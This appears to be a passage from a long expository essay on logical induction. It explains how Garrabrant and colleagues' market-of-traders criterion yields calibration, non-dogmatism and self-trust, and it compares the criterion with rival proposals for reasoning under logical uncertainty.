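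Their example is a very slow program that takes a number *n* and always prints 0, 1 or 2. Peano arithmetic can't prove this for all inputs at once, but it can for each input separately, because a full record of the run is a proof. Let *Sₙ* be the sentence "on input *n*, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". *Sₙ* is quick to write down, but suppose the deductive process doesn't list it until day 10*ⁿ*. Someone who waited for the proof would give *Sₙ* a credence of 0 until then. Ann has to be nearly certain of it by day *n*, for every large enough *n*.

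Otherwise, on infinitely many days she would price a ticket below some fixed amount less than a dollar, say 95 cents. A trader could buy one ticket on such a day, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents in profit and repeat. It would never have more than one unsettled ticket, so it would never risk as much as a dollar. The waits would be enormous. A ticket bought on day 3 would pay on day 1,000, and one bought on day 1,000 would not pay until day 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But the trader's profits would have no upper limit, and the criterion doesn't limit how long they take to arrive.

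Garrabrant and colleagues compare Ann to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

The choice to check the *n*th sentence on day *n* is arbitrary and makes little difference. The list of only the sentences numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is still efficiently computable, so Ann must also be nearly certain of sentence number *n*² by day *n*. For large *n*, her credence in the *n*th sentence stays close to 1 on every day after day *n*.

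### Lists that look random

For many lists of sentences, no quick method predicts which ones are true. Suppose Peano arithmetic settles every sentence on a list and a proportion *p* of them are true. Suppose also that the proportion is still *p* in any infinite selection an efficient rule can make from the list, even if the rule uses Ann's prices (in a continuous way, as traders must). Garrabrant and colleagues call such a list pseudorandom and prove that Ann's credence on day *n* in the *n*th sentence tends to *p*.

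Suppose *p* is 10% and Ann keeps charging 7 cents. A trader buys a ticket, waits until the deductive process settles it, and buys another. An efficient rule selects these tickets, so about 10% of them pay out, and the trader gains an average of 3 cents on each. It might have bad luck at first, but its losses have a limit because the average gain eventually outweighs them. If Ann kept charging 13 cents, a trader could sell tickets to her instead. So if the digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, Ann can no longer give every digit a 0.91 credence of being 7.

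Garrabrant and colleagues sum up the result by saying that a logical inductor gives a probability of about 10% to "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" when *n* is large and late digits are hard to predict. Their formal example uses the digit at position Ack(*n*, *n*), where Ack is the Ackermann function. This position is 3, 7 and 61 for the first three values of *n*, and for the fourth it is a number far too long to write out. The example needs such distant digits because the *n*th digit takes only polynomial time to calculate. A trader could therefore calculate it on day *n*, and Ann's credence would have to approach 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't.

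The example assumes that a tenth of the digits at these positions are 7s and that no efficient rule can pick out a subset where 7s are more or less common. Garrabrant and colleagues do not prove this. A proof that π is normal would not be enough, because a normal number can have any digits at such widely spaced positions.

The assumption also depends on Ann, since the rules can use her prices. For example, a logical inductor that spent enough time on each day's prices could calculate the digits at the positions 10*ⁿ*, and a rule could then find the 7s by looking for high prices. The list would not be pseudorandom for that inductor, so the theorem would not require a credence of 10%.

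### Calibration

If Ann's credence in the *n*th sentence of a list is between 0.79 and 0.81 on infinitely many days *n*, and the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, then it converges to a value between 0.79 and 0.81. The precise theorem counts days near the edges of the range only in part, and applies to sentences that Peano arithmetic proves or disproves. If only 60% of the sentences were true, a trader could sell Ann tickets for about 80 cents each and gain an average of 20 cents per ticket, as long as it kept its orders small enough to limit the risk from unsettled tickets. This theorem concerns the *n*th sentence on day *n*, but it constrains only long-run averages.

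The proportion doesn't always converge. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a list whose first sentence says that the digit of π at position Ack(1, 1) is even. The next ten sentences say the same about position Ack(2, 2), the next hundred about Ack(3, 3), and so on. If nobody can predict these digits, 50% is a sensible credence in each sentence. But if the fourth digit is even, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the fifth is odd, at least 10,000 of the first 11,111 are false. Someone who always answered 50% would look badly calibrated most of the time.

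For such lists, the calibration theorem guarantees only that the proportion of truths returns close to Ann's credence infinitely often. Another theorem gives a stronger guarantee for lists that count as pseudorandom when tested only with selections spread out enough for one sentence to be settled before the next few arrive. This list can still meet that standard, and if it does, Ann's credences must tend to 50%.

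Calibration alone is easy to fake. A forecaster whose "80%" sentences come true too rarely can give 80% to a few sentences that she knows are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result. For any infinite set of sentences that an efficient rule can select, even a rule that uses Ann's prices, if the difference between her average credence and the proportion of true sentences converges, it converges to zero.

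### Claims that exclude each other

Ann soon becomes confident that the slow program will print 0, 1 or 2, but she may have no idea which. Her credences in the three outputs must still sum to nearly 1. If Peano arithmetic proves, for every *n*, that exactly one of the *n*th group of sentences is true, the sum of her credences in that group on day *n* tends to 1. If it proves only that *at most* one is true, the sum may be lower, but any excess over 1 must tend to 0.

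Suppose her credences in the three outputs kept adding up to 1.2. A trader could sell her a ticket on each for a total of $1.20. Once the deductive process had ruled out the worlds in which two of the outputs are correct, the trader would owe her at most a dollar, so it would be at least 20 cents ahead. It could then do the same with a later input. This is the classical Dutch book for additivity, and the trader doesn't have to predict what the program will print.

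The same holds for any relation we can write as a sum or an inequality, provided that an efficient program can list the cases. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, Ann's credences in each group must eventually add up to about 3, even if she can't tell which three are true. If each sentence on one list implies its partner on another, she can't remain noticeably more confident in the sentences than in their partners.

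On Pettigrew's account, Ann could coherently be more confident of *A* than of *B* until she proved that *A* implies *B*. A logical inductor has to respect such an implication before anyone proves it, if the implication belongs to a pattern that the inductor has had enough time to learn.

### Sentences that no proof will settle

Ann's limiting credence in any sentence independent of Peano arithmetic is strictly between 0 and 1, a theorem called non-dogmatism. One such sentence is *C*, "Peano arithmetic is consistent". The theorem constrains only the limit of her credences in each sentence, so Ann can still give *C* a credence of 0 on day 23.

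Suppose her price for *C* sank towards 0. A trader with a dollar could buy one ticket when the price reached 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. After ten purchases it would have spent less than a dollar on tickets worth $10 in the worlds where *C* is true. Those worlds are never ruled out, so its possible gains would have no limit, although it could never lose more than its dollar. If the price climbed towards a dollar, a trader could sell tickets in the same way.

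The criterion doesn't determine the limit of the credence in an independent sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the limit is at least some constant times 2⁻ᵏ away from both 0 and 1, where *k* is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. The constant is the same for every independent sentence but depends on the logical inductor, so for a given inductor the guaranteed distance is larger for simpler sentences.

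Ann is much more confident about limited versions of *C*. Let *f* be any computable function, however fast it grows. Her credence on day *n* in "no proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols leads from Peano's axioms to a contradiction" tends to 1. Each of these sentences is provable, because a computer could check every proof up to that length, so the trader from provability induction would exploit her if her credences did not tend to 1. She comes to expect no contradiction within any limit we specify, but because she is not Gaifman inductive, she remains unsure whether there is one at all.

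A person who trusted every theory until somebody found a contradiction in it would also pass this test, but Ann must also learn to distrust inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists only inconsistent theories, her credence on day *n* that the *n*th theory is inconsistent tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

*C* is equivalent to the claim that a program searching for a contradiction never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will halt, but Ann can still learn patterns. For an efficiently computable list of programs, her credence on day *n* behaves as follows:

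| The programs on the list | Sentence about the *n*th program | Ann's credence tends to |
|---|---|---|
| All halt | "It halts" | 1 |
| Never halt, and Peano arithmetic proves it | "It halts" | 0 |
| Never halt, with or without a proof | "It halts within *f*(*n*) steps" | 0 |

All three rows follow from provability induction. A program that runs forever, though nobody can prove that it does, is like *C*. Ann can't rule out that it will eventually halt, but she learns not to wait for it to halt.

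Because her limiting credence in *C* is positive, she can also estimate how likely other statements are if *C* is true. Early on, these conditional credences may be nonsense. If she has not yet learned how "and" works, she might have a credence of 0.12 in "*A* and *C*" but only 0.01 in *C*. Dividing the first by the second would give a conditional credence of 12, so the definition caps the result at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless prove that the conditional credences form a logical inductor for the stronger theory that has *C* as an extra axiom, so all the theorems about Ann apply to them too.

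### Beliefs about her own prices

Peano arithmetic can describe any computation, including the one that produces Ann's prices, so some of the sentences she prices are about her own prices. Suppose the *n*th sentence on a list is "Ann's price for *Aₙ* today is between 60 and 70 cents", where "today" is day *n*. Her credence in that sentence on day *n* must be close to 1 when her price for *Aₙ* is comfortably inside the range, and close to 0 when it is comfortably outside. Otherwise a trader, whose orders may depend on both prices, could profit by comparing them. The trader's orders must vary continuously, so they shrink to nothing near 60 and 70 cents, and the theorem doesn't guarantee either result there.

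Let *Lₙ* be the sentence "Ann's price for *Lₙ* on day *n* is below 80 cents." Like *Q*, it is about its own price. Traders could exploit any price for *Q* when they could switch abruptly from buying to selling. Ann's price for *Lₙ* on day *n* tends to 80 cents as *n* grows, and if 80 cents is replaced by any other threshold strictly between 0 and a dollar, her price tends to that threshold.

As with *Q*, if she kept the price noticeably below the threshold, a trader could profit by buying, and if she kept it noticeably above, by selling. Only prices very close to 80 cents leave continuous traders without a profitable bet.

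The price can be slightly above or below 80 cents, as long as no efficient trader can make money from the difference. By the theorem about averages, the proportion of these sentences that are true must come back close to 80% infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. As ten o'clock approaches, confidence in either answer gives you reason to doubt it, and your credence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will measure it as below 80%.

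### Trusting later beliefs

To say what Ann expects her later prices to be, we need a way to price an unknown quantity *X*, which we suppose is between 0 and 1. On day *n*, Garrabrant and colleagues average Ann's credences in "*X* is greater than 0", "*X* is greater than 1/*n*", and so on up to "*X* is greater than (*n* − 1)/*n*". This average is the price of a bundle of 1/*n* of a ticket on each of those sentences, and the bundle pays within 1/*n* dollars of *X*.

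Ann's price on day *n* for the *n*th sentence, *Aₙ*, must approach the price she expects it to have on a later day, such as day 2*n*. Garrabrant and colleagues derive this "no expected net update" theorem from earlier results, but we can also describe a trader that would exploit a violation. Suppose Ann charges 50 cents for a ticket on *Aₙ* and expects its price to be 60 cents on day 2*n*. The trader buys the ticket for 50 cents and sells her, for 60 cents, a bundle that pays the ticket's price on day 2*n*. On that day, it sells the ticket and uses the proceeds to pay what it owes on the bundle. It keeps 10 cents, apart from a rounding error that shrinks as *n* grows. Ann lost money in the same way when she violated Reflection, by buying at noon and selling in the evening.

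This theorem doesn't show that Ann trusts her later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) point out that someone with a credence of 0.5 in *A* might be sure that she will later give it 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. She expects her later credence to be 0.5 on average, the same as it is now, but she also expects to be completely wrong.

The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, on the supposition that her price for *Aₙ* on day 2*n* will be above 80 cents, Ann's credence in *Aₙ* on day *n* must be at least 0.8, with an error that vanishes as *n* grows. Suppose that on day *n* she offers these two bets:

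- for 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the later price is above 80 cents
- for 30 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the later price is above 80 cents *and* *Aₙ* is true

The second bet should cost at least 80% as much as the first, or 40 cents. A trader buys the second bet from her for 30 cents and sells her 0.8 of the first for 40 cents, which puts the trader 10 cents ahead. If the later price is 80 cents or less, neither bet pays and the trader keeps the 10 cents. If the later price is higher, the trader owes 80 cents on the first bet, but the second is now an ordinary ticket on *Aₙ*. The trader sells that ticket back to her for more than 80 cents, which covers the debt and leaves the trader still at least 10 cents ahead.

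Self-trust is close to Reflection, but it doesn't require the woman who ate spaghetti to adopt the credence she will have after she forgets. If she forgot her dinners year after year and traded on her faulty memory, she would lose money every time and would not be a logical inductor. The theorem applies only to reasoners whose later prices also meet the logical induction criterion, and even then only in the long run.

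It also differs from Reflection in what Ann may know about her later price. On day 2*n*, the trader above sells one ticket if the price is just over 80 cents and none if it is just under, a jump the continuity rule forbids. The actual theorem therefore uses bets whose payoff rises gradually from nothing to the full amount as the later price rises from 80 cents to, say, 81. The trader then sells a matching fraction of a ticket. That price range can narrow as *n* grows, but it must never shrink to a point.

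Reflection would be false if it assumed exact knowledge of the later price. Let *Mₙ* be the sentence "Ann's price for *Mₙ* on day 2*n* will be below 80 cents". If Ann supposes on day *n* that the later price will be exactly 80 cents, she should be almost certain that *Mₙ* is false, but Reflection would require a credence of 0.8. She would be relying on information that she could not use when setting the later price. If she supposes only that the price will be extremely close to 80 cents, she can't tell whether it will be below 80 cents, and her credence in *Mₙ* should be about 0.8.

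## What the criterion does not justify, and rival criteria

The theorems about Ann all describe the long run, so they allow her to have any credences today. This is the most serious objection to using the logical induction criterion as a standard of rational belief.

### No finite record can break the rule

Suppose that for a million days Ann has a credence of 0.91 that each decimal digit of π is a 7, and then switches to the algorithm's prices. By Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on finite perturbations, she is a logical inductor. Bob uses the algorithm's prices for a million days and then gives every sentence a credence of 0.5 forever. He isn't a logical inductor, because a trader can buy a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2" from him for 50 cents every day. But Bob would have been the better adviser during the first million days. Every person and computer stops after finitely many days, so no record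 of actual credences can violate the criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that a logical inductor always corrects its errors, even if it occasionally becomes certain of something silly, such as that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. That is true, but the theorem does not bound how long the correction takes.

A better reply is that no theory could do what the objection asks. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) say that no theory can tell us how best to use ten hours of computing time on any problem, or at what odds to bet on a conjecture with a colleague, so they ask only that a reasoner learn from a long series of problems. Someone who can't predict the binary digits of π must eventually treat them as coin tosses, but she need not do so from the start. The criterion therefore can't fix Ann's first credences. That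 limit is still a loss, because a classical Dutch book can expose a mistake in a single day's credences.

A stricter criterion could limit how much each trader may win. The algorithm guarantees such limits. Ann's early credences would violate any sensible limit, since someone who sold her one ticket at each of the first million places would gain $810,200. But the algorithm's limits depend on each trader's position in an arbitrary list of programs, so they don't provide a standard for judging anyone else.

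### The choice of traders

Garrabrant and colleagues note that their construction would work just as well with only linear-time traders, although the resulting prices would lack some of the desirable properties. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that the choice of polynomial time matters less than it seems. Any logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, meet the criterion even against traders that need exponential time to write their *n*th order, provided that we apply the criterion using the sentences proved by those days.

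The proof uses the fact that a polynomial-time trader has more time on later days. For large *n*, it has enough time by the *n*th day in this series to do any calculation that takes time exponential in *n*, so it could copy an exponential-time trader on these days and do nothing on the others. If we admit more powerful traders, then, Ann has to learn some patterns sooner, but she would have learned them eventually anyway.

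Still, reasoners who face different traders can disagree forever. Suppose Ann is a logical inductor, and let *Hₙ* be the sentence "Ann's price for *Hₙ* on day *n* is below 50 cents". As *n* grows, her price for *Hₙ* on day *n* tends to 50 cents. Suppose Bob sets his prices against a larger class of traders, including some with enough time to calculate Ann's prices. He is a logical inductor too, because this class includes every polynomial-time trader, but his price for *Hₙ* on day *n* approaches $1 when the sentence is true and $0 when it is false.

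Ann and Bob can't settle the disagreement by averaging their prices. As *the set of logical inductors is not convex* points out, their average price is close to 75 cents when *Hₙ* is true and 25 cents when it is false. A trader can buy when the price is near 75 cents and sell when it is near 25, gaining about 25 cents each time. Under the classical standard, by contrast, the average of two coherent sets of credences is always coherent, because both lie in the convex hull of the worlds.

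### The choice of theory

The deductive process is also a choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction assumes a formal theory and so can't explain why anyone should trust that theory. They want the explanation to be that formal theories make a lot of money on the market. The criterion can't provide this, because it counts traders' gains only in worlds where every sentence the deductive process has listed is true. If the axioms were inconsistent, the deductive process would eventually rule out every world. After that, no trader could add to its gains, so any prices would meet the criterion.

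Ann can put off the choice by starting with a deductive process that lists only truths of logic. Suppose she wants to know what follows from ZFC, the standard theory of sets, which has infinitely many axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if ZFC is consistent, her limiting credence that the first *n* axioms are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large *n* is. If she treated the axioms like separate coin tosses, that credence would shrink to zero as *n* grew. Because it doesn't, she can condition on the axioms and get a logical inductor for ZFC.

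Ann still needs another reason to condition on ZFC rather than a rival theory. The process can also list things other than mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that it could report the pixels of a webcam image, in which case Ann would learn to predict the image.

### Traders that Ann will never meet

Ann can refuse to bet, as she could in the classical argument, and nobody will ever trade with her for infinitely many days. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed logical induction on his blog in *Stuff That's Happened* (2016), and Matt Leifer commented that it solves a problem that never existed. Leifer thinks accepting a losing bet is irrational only if you *believe* that it is sure to lose, so Ann must be certain only of what she already takes to be certain. He treats facts about the world in the same way. Someone who thinks that the next car can't be both red and green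 should add her credences in the two colours, until she sees a red car with green racing stripes. On this view, logical induction describes one way of learning about mathematics from examples, but it doesn't show that everyone must learn this way.

This is close to Hacking's proposal and shares its weakness of hardly restricting credences in unproved sentences. Another commenter, Corey, replied that the demand for omniscience doesn't come only from bets. Cox's theorem leads to the same demand by deriving the laws of probability from a few conditions on any numerical measure of plausibility that extends propositional logic.

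A more direct answer to Leifer is that the traders represent ways Ann could have reasoned. Garrabrant and colleagues compare them to the experts in a forecasting method that combines many people's advice, except that a trader doesn't need an opinion about what is true. In their algorithm, Ann runs all the traders herself. If one of them could win from her forever on sentences the deductive process settles, she has never found a pattern that she could have found by a quick method. That is a fault in her reasoning even if nobody bets. The reply is less convincing when the gains depend on sentences that no proof will ever settle.

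### The missing converse

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the criterion implies many desirable properties, but nobody has proved the converse, that any reasoner with those properties must satisfy the criterion. Expected utility theory has such results, the representation theorems. Without them, maximizing expected utility would be just one method with some attractive features. Since logical induction lacks such a result, a weaker or quite different criterion might account for everything we like about logical inductors.

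As a partial result, the prices of any logical inductor are also the prices of some market in which every polynomial-time trader takes part. To build this market, we add one more trader that always takes the other side of everyone else's combined order, so every purchase has a matching sale at the given prices. None of the polynomial-time traders can win without limit while risking only a limited amount, so if we give each of them a small enough share of the market, the extra trader's losses stay limited and it never runs out of money. But the proof starts from prices that already meet the criterion, so it doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt the criterion.

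### Prices that never change

The criterion excludes some prices that look ideal. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, by a forum author who writes as Diffractor, proves that if the price of each sentence never changes, some efficient trader exploits the prices.

Suppose the language can describe an endless string of bits about which the axioms say nothing. There are 2ᵐ possible claims about what the first *m* bits are, and exactly one is true. Their prices must add up to a dollar, because otherwise a trader could repeat the same Dutch book every day. So at least one costs no more than 1/2ᵐ dollars.

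The trader works through the claims in order of length. Each day it sells the tickets it holds, for exactly what it paid, and spends a dollar on tickets for the next claim. It never risks more than that dollar. But at least one of the 1,024 claims about the first ten bits costs less than a tenth of a cent, so when the trader reaches that claim, its dollar buys at least 1,024 tickets. They would be worth at least $1,024 if the claim were true, and no proof will ever refute the claim. With longer claims, the possible gain has no limit.

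The post builds the same kind of tree in Peano arithmetic out of statements about consistency. A commenter pointed out that some branches contradict themselves and suggested using self-referential sentences instead.

The theorem implies that someone who used the limits of a logical inductor's prices as her own prices every day would not meet the criterion. This is odd, because those limits are the coherent, non-dogmatic credences that Ann would reach if she could think forever. So coherence and non-dogmatism don't imply the criterion by themselves, and a converse would need a further condition, such as computable prices. The theorem also doesn't determine which limits a logical inductor's prices can have.

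*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* concludes that the criterion seems too strong and suggests two ways to weaken it:

- Ignore a trader's unlimited gains if the worlds where it makes them have a total weight of zero.
- Require the trader's net worth to tend to infinity in some world, and not just to reach new heights now and then. Even in its best world, the trader above is a dollar behind most of the time.

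The commenter sketched a trader that would exploit fixed prices even under the second proposal. Like the trader that enforces non-dogmatism, it halves its spending with each purchase and keeps every ticket, but each claim it buys is cheaper and more specific than the one before. If all the claims are true, its net worth tends to infinity. The first proposal would not count this gain, because the weight of the worlds where all the claims are true falls to zero along with the claims' price.

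We can also defend the criterion as it stands. No program can compute coherent credences for all the sentences of arithmetic, so Ann could not have used her limiting prices. The fixed prices that a program can compute are incoherent, so a trader can exploit them with an ordinary Dutch book.

### What the algorithm cannot do

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend their algorithm for practical use. Apart from its running time, a major limitation is that Ann can't concentrate on one question. If she has to bet on *D*, the sentence that the quadrillionth digit of π is a 7, she can't direct her effort towards sentences that bear on it. She therefore can't use Pettigrew's advice to reason only when the answer is worth the effort. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a separate program could select what to reason about, using a logical inductor to predict which facts are likely to be related.

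"Logical Induction" also claims only a weak solution to the problem of old evidence. Over time, a logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in what it has already seen, so old facts can come to support new ideas. But the hard part of Einstein's work was inventing the theory that explained Mercury's orbit, whereas a logical inductor finds its "theories" by trying every polynomial-time method in turn.

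Finally, nobody has shown that a logical inductor reasons well from false mathematical suppositions. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. Now that the theorem has been proved, anything can be derived from its negation, including that 1 = 2. The earlier answer seems better, and mathematicians reason this way whenever they use proof by contradiction. Ann's credences conditional on the theorem being false may well be sensible before the proof appears. But her credence that it is false tends to 0, and the existing theorems then give no guarantees about her conditional credences.

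Such suppositions come up whenever a program compares its options, because it has to evaluate what would happen if it chose each one. Which option it will choose is a fact of arithmetic, so all but one of these suppositions are mathematically false.

### Testing choices instead of prices

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid these suppositions by judging an agent only on the rewards she actually receives. She faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, she chooses an option, estimates its reward as a number from 0 to 1, and then gets the reward. We compare her with a set of hypotheses, such as all the programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis also recommends an option and promises a reward. She is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if she meets two conditions:

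- Her estimates are not too high in the long run. For any positive margin, the average difference between her estimates and her rewards eventually stays below it.
- She has grounds for rejecting any hypothesis that promises more than she estimates in infinitely many rounds. She must have tested it by choosing what it recommended, and the total of the rewards minus the promises in those tests must fall without limit over the rounds in which she rejects it.

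Suppose in round *t* she can take either a known amount *x* or the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ, which pays 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises *x*. Its promises are always correct, so after some point her estimate must be at least *x*. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If she has no way to predict the digits, her tests of it will pay 0.5 on average, so she can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true for a promise of any other amount below 0.5.

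Her estimates must therefore approach or exceed the larger of *x* and 0.5, and because she can't overestimate, she must earn that much on average. To do so, she must take the digit in nearly every round where *x* is below 0.5 and the known amount in nearly every round where *x* is above 0.5.

The theory also covers rewards that depend on the agent's own program. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if her program chooses A and 0 if it doesn't. If she knew everything about her program, she would know which option she would choose, and would then prefer the other one. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A almost every time, because B pays nothing whenever she chooses it, and a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.5 for A is always right.

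Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet their criterion in only slightly more time than the hypotheses are allowed. It holds an auction among the hypotheses for each decision. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, but each gets a small regular allowance, so the agent keeps retesting even those that have failed.

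In this theory, safety from exploitation follows from the criterion. If the agent can easily identify an option that guarantees some amount in each round, then in the long run her average reward will be at least the average of those amounts. So if she is free to turn down bets, a bookie can't keep taking money from her. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that two such agents playing a game against each other can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than she could guarantee on her own.

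But these guarantees again hold only in the long run, and the criterion doesn't make anyone's credences coherent. Whether a modified version would is an open question.

### Bets on sentences that nobody can check

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh keep a market of polynomial-time traders but change what a ticket is. An ordinary ticket on "Bob will die" can pay when he dies. A ticket on "Bob is immortal" can pay a dollar at once, on condition that the owner returns it if Bob dies. But for some sentences, no observation or calculation would be certain to reveal their truth if they are true, or their falsehood if they are false.

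Settling such a sentence provisionally on day *t* by considering only the numbers up to *t* can give the wrong answer every day. For example, "some number is at least as large as every number" is true of the numbers up to any *t* but false of all numbers together. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, once the language allows four alternating layers of "some" and "every", no computable rule can give every ticket a value that tends to $1 if its sentence is true and $0 if it is false.

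They therefore turn each ticket into a game. The owner of a ticket on "some number has property *F*" may name finitely many numbers and exchange the ticket for one on the claim that at least one of them has *F*. If the ticket is on "every number has property *F*", the opponent names the numbers, and the owner must accept a ticket on the claim that all of them have *F*. The exchanges continue until a computer can check the remaining claim. For example, if the ticket is on "the digit 7 occurs infinitely often in π", the opponent might name position 1,000. The owner could reply with positions 1,001 to 1,100, and would win if any of them held a 7.

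These tickets give a different result for *C*, the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent". A logical inductor's price for *C* could settle at 70 cents. In the game, the opponent must name numbers that might encode a proof of a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, so the ticket's owner always wins.

The drawback is that prices no longer measure credences. A trader could be sure that some number has a certain property but pay very little for the ticket because she doesn't know how to find the number. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect this feature with constructivism, the view that proving something exists requires a way to produce it.

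### Presuming independence

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu did not use bets in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They started from the way mathematicians often treat two quantities as unrelated until they find a reason not to. For example, about one number in 13.8 is prime near a million. If we presume that whether *n* is prime is unrelated to whether *n* + 2 is prime, the chance that both are prime is about 0.52%. But if *n* is odd then so is *n* + 2, and accounting for this doubles the estimate to 1.05%. A similar argument about multiples of 3 lowers it to 0.79%.

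"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" considers a general procedure that would take a quantity and a list of heuristic arguments and return an estimate. It describes properties the procedure should have, but leaves open whether any procedure has them all. Unlike logical induction, this approach addresses what to believe today given the arguments we already have. But it has no counterpart to the Dutch book, so it doesn't explain what would be wrong with someone who refused to presume independence.

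### The problem in 2026

Levine introduces logical uncertainty through programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates with another if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. A practical version searches only for proofs up to a certain length, and if it finds none, it has no way to estimate the probability of cooperation. Levine presents logical induction as one way to estimate that probability. Mercier and colleagues, who want probabilities that a program could compute, note that ignoring the logical relations between sentences would make the task easier but remove the reason for using a logical language.

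Dragonevskiy asks how coherent a language model is, and limits the number of sentences in a bet instead of the bettor's running time. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.5 to each of three sentences, no two of which can be true together. Nobody can make a sure profit by betting against the agent on only two of them, because 0.5 + 0.5 is not more than 1. But a bookie who sells the agent a $1 ticket on each of the three, at 50 cents a ticket, collects $1.50 and pays out at most $1. For any fixed number of sentences per bet, a computer can check for Dutch books like this in polynomial time, so a single day's credences can fail this standard.

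Bets on a few sentences at a time can also constrain credence in the conclusion of a long argument. Suppose an agent is certain of the first line of a ten-step proof, and each step uses the previous line and one new premise, to which she gives a credence of 0.99. The axioms let her credence fall by at most 0.01 at each step, so she must give the conclusion at least 0.9. If she gives it less, her credence has fallen by more than 0.01 at some step, and a bookie can take money from her by betting on the three sentences in that step.
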